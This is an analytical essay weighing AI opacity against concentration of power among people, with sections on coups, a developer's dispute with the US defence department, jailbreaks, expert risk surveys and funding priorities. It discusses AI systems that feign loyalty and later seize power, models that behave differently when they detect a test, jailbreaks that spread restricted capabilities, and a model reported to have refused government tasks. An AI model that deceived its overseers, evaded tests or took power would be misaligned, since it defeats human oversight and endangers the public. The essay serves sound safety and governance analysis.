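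An AI system may have learned to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance about what to do when the two conflict. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, somebody has to decide in advance whose judgment the system should follow. A leader could give it false reports about an emergency, and it might have less background knowledge than a human officer to judge them by. A leader could also use powerful AI advisers to search for a legal argument that the system would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

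If people could reliably interpret such a system, they could check beforehand what it would do when an order conflicted with the law. With an opaque system, they have to simulate a coup and observe how the system responds, and the result may be misleading if it detects the test.

### A developer's refusal

Developers can refuse too. In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to make its AI model Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

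Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In February 2026 he threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth applied the label.

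Anthropic and the government both worried about concentrated power. Anthropic feared that a government could use AI to watch citizens or to kill without human control. The government objected to a private company limiting what an elected president's armed forces could do. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, although laws can lag far behind what a new technology allows.

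The company's refusal was also a weaker check than a soldier's, because a soldier can refuse an order when it arrives, while Anthropic could refuse only when it negotiated the terms. Its limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude.

Opacity then became an issue in court. The government first argued that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after the department deployed it. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In her view, the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on was a lack of trust.

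The government had also applied the label under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that its motives did not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited government tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

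At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The case is not over, as Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

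If people could reliably interpret the inner workings of models, the department's experts could have checked Claude for hidden restrictions, and Anthropic could have shown that there were none. Without that ability, even an honest developer cannot disprove a customer's fear of a hidden flaw. But the same fear applies to every supplier of such models, so it is a poor reason to exclude only one.

Being able to see how Claude works internally would not have ended the dispute either, because both sides knew exactly which two restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep. They disagreed about who had the right to decide.

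### Why developers cannot rule out jailbreaks

A jailbreak tricks a model into giving help that its developers tried to prevent. Amodei points out that developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error.

Developers cannot test every possible prompt. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 words and parts of words, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 items. A trillion tests would cover one in 10⁸⁸ of them. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and developers can sensibly test one example to represent many similar ones. Even so, finding no jailbreak in testing cannot show that none exists.

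Developers also cannot make a complete list of the information a model has learned, because a neural network does not store it as documents that an engineer could search, as in an ordinary database. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps, although the model may still work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Testing the model with questions is unreliable too, because some information may appear only when a user phrases a request in a particular way. Developers may therefore fail to guard against dangerous information they do not know the model contains.

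Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. That would not stop all misuse, because even a perfect view of the model would not show what a user meant to do with its answer. People who have a model's weights can also retrain it, so they do not need a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks weaken the owner's control as well. A company may give a hacking capability to 20 approved customers and believe that nobody else has it, until a jailbreak makes it available to anyone who can use the public version. Opacity can thus spread power that its owners meant to keep. That might be good if the owners wanted to rule everyone else, but terrible if the capability let any user start an epidemic.

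### When understanding adds to power

Researchers who can find the pattern inside a model that produces a behaviour can sometimes strengthen or weaken it, as Anthropic did with a model's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. Developers could use such methods to strengthen a model's refusals. Someone who stole the model, or an owner with bad intentions, could try to use them to weaken the refusals.

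Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" over its competitors, especially in industries where customers value explanations. He meant this to encourage other companies to invest in the field. The same kind of advantage would be far more worrying if someone who wanted to take over a state had it.

Anyone planning a coup has to work out who will support it. Asking human soldiers is dangerous, because one of them may report the plot. Davidson and colleagues note in a footnote that the same uncertainty could apply to military AI. Its developers would probably not have trained it on coups, so nobody would know for certain whether it would join one. A plotter who could reliably find out whether it would join would run much less risk.

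Suppose a general thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his army's robots would obey an order to surround parliament. Failure would mean prison, so he will act only if he is at least 90 per cent sure they would obey, and for now he does nothing. Then his staff develop a scan that shows with certainty what the robots would do, and he keeps it secret. There is a 50 per cent chance that the scan shows they would obey, in which case he goes ahead. The scan has raised the chance of a coup from zero to 50 per cent without making the robots any more obedient.

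The best reply is that the danger comes from the general's secrecy. If parliament saw the same scan at the same time, it could take obedient robots out of service before he used them. Parliament would also be safer than it was before anyone had a scan, when only the general's caution protected it. A more reckless general might have acted on a 50 per cent chance of success.

However, shared inspection works only if parliament gets the results in time, has the power to act on them and knows that the robots have not changed since the scan. Parliament also needs experts who can tell whether the army has left anything out. Publishing every detail could help outsiders find jailbreaks, so inspectors might share the full results only with several institutions that are independent of one another. Those institutions would then have to protect the results from theft, and citizens would have to trust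 them not to collude.

### How concentrated power makes AI harder to check

Concentrated power can also make an AI system more opaque, even if its neural network is no larger than before, because fewer people are able or allowed to study it. If one AI project gets far ahead of the rest, outsiders may lack the expertise and tools to inspect its systems. If its leaders replace their researchers with AI, fewer people are left inside the project to notice a problem.

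Davidson and colleagues think that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that these systems might later seize power from the coup's leaders. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* goes further and argues that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily use other people to control it. A dictator who has removed everyone who might disobey has also removed the people who might have warned him about the AI.

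This assumes that the systems have hidden aims. If they do not, the plotter may simply succeed.

There is also a case for concentrating power. Companies in a close race may feel they have no time to inspect their models, while a project with a secure lead could slow down and do it properly, as Amodei hopes democracies would. But a secure lead may also leave fewer outsiders able to check the result. Whether people end up safer depends on whether the leaders use the extra time for inspection and let others see what they find.

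### Four combinations

The table shows the typical failure for each combination of opacity and control. "Widely checked" means that several independent bodies can inspect the system and stop it. When a few people control a readable system, only they can read it. Most real systems fall in between.

| | A few people control the system | Control is widely checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable system** | The system carries out a harmful order exactly as its owner meant it, and the owner can confirm beforehand that it will obey. | Inspectors see the danger, but they disagree about who should act or act too late. |
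| **Opaque system** | A secret loyalty or an accidental aim goes unnoticed, and the people in charge may be deceived as well. | Every inspector approves the system because none of them can see its flaw, and an outsider may discover a jailbreak first. |

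## Whether the black-box concern should rank lower in AI safety

People who fund or do AI safety work have to divide their money and time between opacity and the power that AI gives to people. Experts who have estimated the size of the dangers rank opacity fairly low. They have said much less about how much further work would reduce each danger, which matters just as much.

### What a panel of experts expected

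Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

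Under business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophe was 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5), 18.0 per cent for power centralisation (12.1 to 24.8) and about 17 per cent for misalignment. With pragmatic measures, these fell to 12, 11 and 9 per cent. Opacity, listed as "lack of transparency or interpretability", was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. With pragmatic measures, its chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5 and 10 per cent.

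The panel therefore rated both human dangers above opacity, but close to misalignment. The four-point gap between weapons and misalignment is small, given that the interval for weapons alone is 12 points wide. The panel gave its highest figure, 21.5 per cent, to "dangerous capabilities". This category covers AI systems that can do things like design weapons or deceive people, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. It is close to what Nielsen means by "power", and its high rating doesn't support either side.

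Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. A computer attack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so none of these figures is the chance that a million people will die. Saeri and colleagues also mention forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths. Those tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

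The panel probably also worried more than most people who know about AI, because some members had volunteered. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. These biases could raise every figure without changing the order, but the mix of specialists could change the order. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that people's training affects whether they expect someone to discover a cheap way to cause mass destruction. He thinks economists have little feeling for how much undiscovered potential there is in the physical world. If he is right, a panel with more chemists might have put weapons further ahead.

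The estimates for both dangers rest on thin evidence. Amodei thinks opacity hides the best evidence of deceptive AI. Nielsen points out that anyone who could describe a detailed route to a catastrophe would have good reason not to publish it. The experts also answered months before AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in 2026, so they could not consider those incidents.

### Why a list of harms may undercount opacity

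One panelist wrote that a lack of transparency has no meaningful consequences for society "in itself", because other items on the list cover the harms that follow from it. Another chose it as one of the three most worrying risks, because without interpretability we cannot know whether a model is lying to us. The two may agree about the effects of opacity and disagree only about whether to count it as a separate risk from the harms that follow from it.

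Statistics on causes of death have the same problem. If a doctor records that a smoker died of lung cancer, a table of deaths by disease will count the death under cancer, not smoking. Suppose experts classify 100 possible AI catastrophes, with 40 under weapons, 35 under misalignment and 25 under power centralisation. Suppose also that opacity is necessary for 4 of the weapons catastrophes, 25 of the misalignment ones and 11 of the power centralisation ones. Making AI readable would then prevent 40 catastrophes, as many as ending the misuse of weapons, but the list would show none under opacity.

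The categories that Saeri and colleagues used make this kind of undercounting more likely. They come from an earlier review that assigned each documented risk to the one category that fitted it best. An expert imagining a coup through an AI system's secret loyalty would probably count it under power centralisation, even if the coup succeeded only because nobody could interpret the system.

Undercounting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the experts gave high figures to other risk factors. A race between AI developers is dangerous only indirectly, because developers in a hurry may release unsafe systems. Yet "competitive dynamics" was among the five most severe risks. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and they gave "governance failure" about 14 per cent. They may believe that racing and weak regulation contribute more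 to catastrophes than opacity does.

The wording may also have influenced the experts. The definition they read of a lack of transparency mentions mistrust, trouble enforcing standards and errors that nobody can find. Those problems suggest a bank that cannot explain why it refused a loan more than they suggest a war. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the experts' answers, since 163 of the 272 claimed expertise in transparency, more than for any other risk.

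Some experts gave weak reasons for worrying about opacity. One blamed black boxes for Boeing crashes, although engineers could read the software involved in the Lion Air crash.

### How podcast guests argue about misuse

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the arguments guests made about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They broke these arguments into separate premises, then grouped the arguments that described the same chain of causes.

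Eight guests argued that the existential risk from AI comes from human misuse. They said that AI is a tool with no will of its own, and treated this as a reason to worry less about existential risk. Seven guests argued that AI would concentrate power in a few organisations or states and make authoritarian control possible. Koçak and colleagues classify the misuse argument as optimistic and the concentrated-power argument as pessimistic. Only three guests argued that AI would enable malicious people to cause a catastrophe, while twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

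The claim that "the real danger is people" can be a warning or a reassurance. Nielsen means it as a warning, because a powerful and obedient system could do enormous damage if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. In his view, ranking the black-box concern lower would free money for other safety work, but wouldn't be a reason to spend less on safety overall.

The guests seldom treated opacity as a danger of its own. Four argued that people would fail to understand or predict an alien kind of mind, and three argued that developers were making systems more powerful without making them safe or understandable. More often, a lack of understanding was one step in an argument about losing control, as one would expect if opacity is a risk factor.

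Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find where they conflict. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if the two sides settled a more basic one. Of the disagreements that remained, 40.1 per cent were about what causes what, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present or past facts, and 11.1 per cent about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

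If this is right, research could narrow much of the dispute, because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts more easily than about values. But the result depends heavily on language models. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model carried out each step separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise the speaker left unstated.

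Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the arguments match what people said, but the students did not check whether the models classified thousands of disagreements correctly. The guests of one podcast are also a poor sample of expert opinion, so the counts of eight and seven show that people make both arguments, but not how many experts accept them.

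### A calculation with invented numbers

Priorities depend on estimates of how large each danger is and how much each measure would reduce it, and these estimates can favour work on the smaller dangers. Suppose that AI carries 10 points of risk, of which 5 come from deliberate misuse, 3 from behaviour that nobody intended, and 2 from hidden human control, such as a secret loyalty. Interpretability research would halve the risks from unintended behaviour and hidden control, removing 2.5 points. For the same money, governments could limit access to the most dangerous capabilities, which would cut deliberate misuse by 40 per cent and remove 2 points. Interpretability would then be the better choice, even though misuse is the largest danger.

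Now suppose that misuse accounts for 8 points and the other two for 1 each. Interpretability removes only 1 point, while access limits remove 3.2. If the percentages stay the same, the two programmes remove the same number of points when misuse accounts for about 5.6 of the 10. A modest disagreement about the future could therefore change which programme a person should support.

The order can also change if people agree about the shares but disagree about side effects. Nielsen argues that work on controlling AI, including interpretability, makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. Suppose he is right, and more obedient machines raise misuse by a fifth, from 5 points to 6. Interpretability would still remove 2.5 points elsewhere, but it would add 1 point of misuse. Its net benefit would be 1.5 points, less than the 2 from access limits.

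| Assumptions | Risk removed by interpretability | Risk removed by access limits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse 5, unintended behaviour 3, hidden control 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Misuse 8, unintended behaviour 1, hidden control 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Misuse 5, unintended behaviour 3, hidden control 2, and obedience raises misuse by a fifth | 1.5 | 2 |

Even a 10% rise in misuse would make the two programmes equal in the third case. Nobody has measured this effect, and interpretability could instead reduce misuse. If it helped developers block jailbreaks and so cut misuse by 10%, it would remove 3 points in all.

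Access limits can have side effects too. They leave the most dangerous capabilities with a few companies and governments, which may make it easier for someone there to seize power. If the limits raised hidden control from 2 points to 3, their net benefit would be only 1 point.

The two programmes can also make each other more useful. If obedience raises misuse to 6 points and access limits then cut it by 40 per cent, 3.6 points of misuse remain. Interpretability leaves 2.5 points of the other dangers, so the total is 6.1. Together the programmes remove 3.9 points, more than the 3.5-point sum of their separate benefits, because access limits also prevent some of the extra misuse that obedience causes. Someone who accepts Nielsen's causal claim therefore has a reason to insist on access limits wherever interpretability succeeds, but not necessarily to oppose interpretability.

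We cannot tell from the Delphi panel's figures which row of the table is right. Its 21 per cent for weapons and 17 per cent for misalignment look more like the first division of risk than the second, but the categories overlap, so we cannot add them up to 10 points. Saeri and colleagues also say they did not study how easily people could reduce each risk.

The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 47 per cent for misalignment and 39 per cent for power centralisation. These figures provide only a hint, because the differences are small and each expert may have imagined different measures. One expert did call power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

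### Matching measures to dangers

Interpretability and access limits are only two of the available measures, and most of the others address, at least partly, both AI's opacity and the danger of a few people with destructive power.

| Measure | What it could help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Harm from unintended aims and secret loyalties | A harmful order that a system openly obeys |
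| Outside evaluators, who test the model | Unintended behaviour, and dangerous help to users | Behaviour that a model shows only when it detects no test |
| Audits, which examine the company | Ignored warnings and unauthorised changes | Flaws that nobody at the company has noticed |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA | Computer attacks, coups, and people who make their own DNA |
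| Security of model weights | Theft, and a system copying itself out of the laboratory | Harmful orders from the rightful owner |
| Chip controls | The spread of the largest systems to more groups | Misuse by groups that already have the chips |
| Limits on who commands a system | One leader's use of AI to seize power | A secret loyalty that overrides the official rules |

DNA-synthesis screening is an example of a safety measure that does not depend on understanding AI. Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before sending anything. The check is the same whether the order comes from a terrorist or from an AI agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it. But screening can miss dangerous sequences that are not on the company's list, and a customer may look for a supplier that does not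 screen.

Outside evaluators test a model's behaviour, and might give it a thousand tasks to see whether it cheats or helps with a weapon. Auditors examine how the company runs the model, and might ask whether anyone reads the company's alerts and who can change the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people use. An audit could have exposed the weaknesses behind OpenAI's dismissed alarm and the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions before those weaknesses did harm, without any advance in interpretability.

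Limits on command deal most directly with concentrated power. For example, a law could require a general, a minister and a judge to approve certain orders before a military AI system carries them out. Developers would have to build this rule into the system, and someone would have to confirm that it held in an emergency. An engineer can read the rule if it is in ordinary software that stands between the officials and the AI, but if the AI itself has to interpret the law, checking the rule means studying a black box. People who worry mainly about tyrants may therefore need interpretability to make their preferred measure work.

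Measures that address several dangers are attractive to anyone who is unsure how the risk divides. If outside evaluation cut all three kinds of risk by a quarter, it would remove 2.5 of the 10 points whatever the shares were. In the table, interpretability removes as little as 1 point and access limits as little as 2. Access limits still do best if misuse accounts for 8 points, so anyone confident of that should prefer them.

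Few of these measures are firmly in place. Saeri and colleagues note that mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability in other dangerous industries put pressure on the people who could prevent accidents. They wrote in June 2026 that comparable mechanisms for AI "are nascent or absent". Companies voluntarily adopted many of the protections that appeared in 2025 and 2026, such as OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and can often reverse them.

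Companies also have a reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on securing its weights and this prevents $1 billion of harm, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the developer. Society gains $900 million, but the developer loses $50 million, and a competitor that spends nothing can charge less. This argument applies to interpretability as well as to limits on misuse, so it supports rules that every developer has to follow without favouring either concern over the other.

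### Whether the work strengthens companies or society

Nielsen suggests that people choosing what to work on ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He puts most alignment research in the first group. His alternatives include differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

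He also gives a reason to distrust the field's priorities. Companies pay for technical safety work that makes their products more acceptable, so this work grows with the companies, and people may mistake its size for its importance. Some employees have told him that only people inside the major companies can contribute meaningfully to safety. If he is right, the large number of researchers studying models' internals is weak evidence that opacity is the largest danger.

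The test depends on who gains from the work, so it does not rule out all interpretability research. A university's work clearly passes if it produces a method that inspectors can use on any company's model, because this gives other people a check on the company. A company that studies its own model's internals and keeps the methods as an advantage over competitors makes itself stronger, so its work does not clearly pass.

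The test is harder to apply to the security of model weights. This security seems to fail the test because it protects a company's most valuable property. But without it, thieves could copy a powerful system and spread the dangerous capabilities that Nielsen fears. Chip controls raise the same difficulty, since they strengthen the companies that can still buy the chips. The test is therefore unreliable for measures that slow the spread of AI by limiting it to a few organizations. Nielsen also admits that he does not see a complete path to success for work outside the companies.

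His argument about money is stronger. Suppose companies would fund four-fifths of the interpretability programme in the first row of the table without help. A charity that funded the rest would remove only 0.5 points of risk, but it might remove much more by supporting access limits that nobody else would fund.

But companies will not fund all interpretability research equally. They have good commercial reasons to find out why a model makes mistakes, and much weaker reasons to pay outsiders to check whether it is secretly loyal to their chief executive. In the calculation, halving the risk from hidden control is worth 1 point, and a charity that funded independent inspectors might be responsible for most of that point. The charity would be treating the black box as a serious problem because a few people could use it to gain power.
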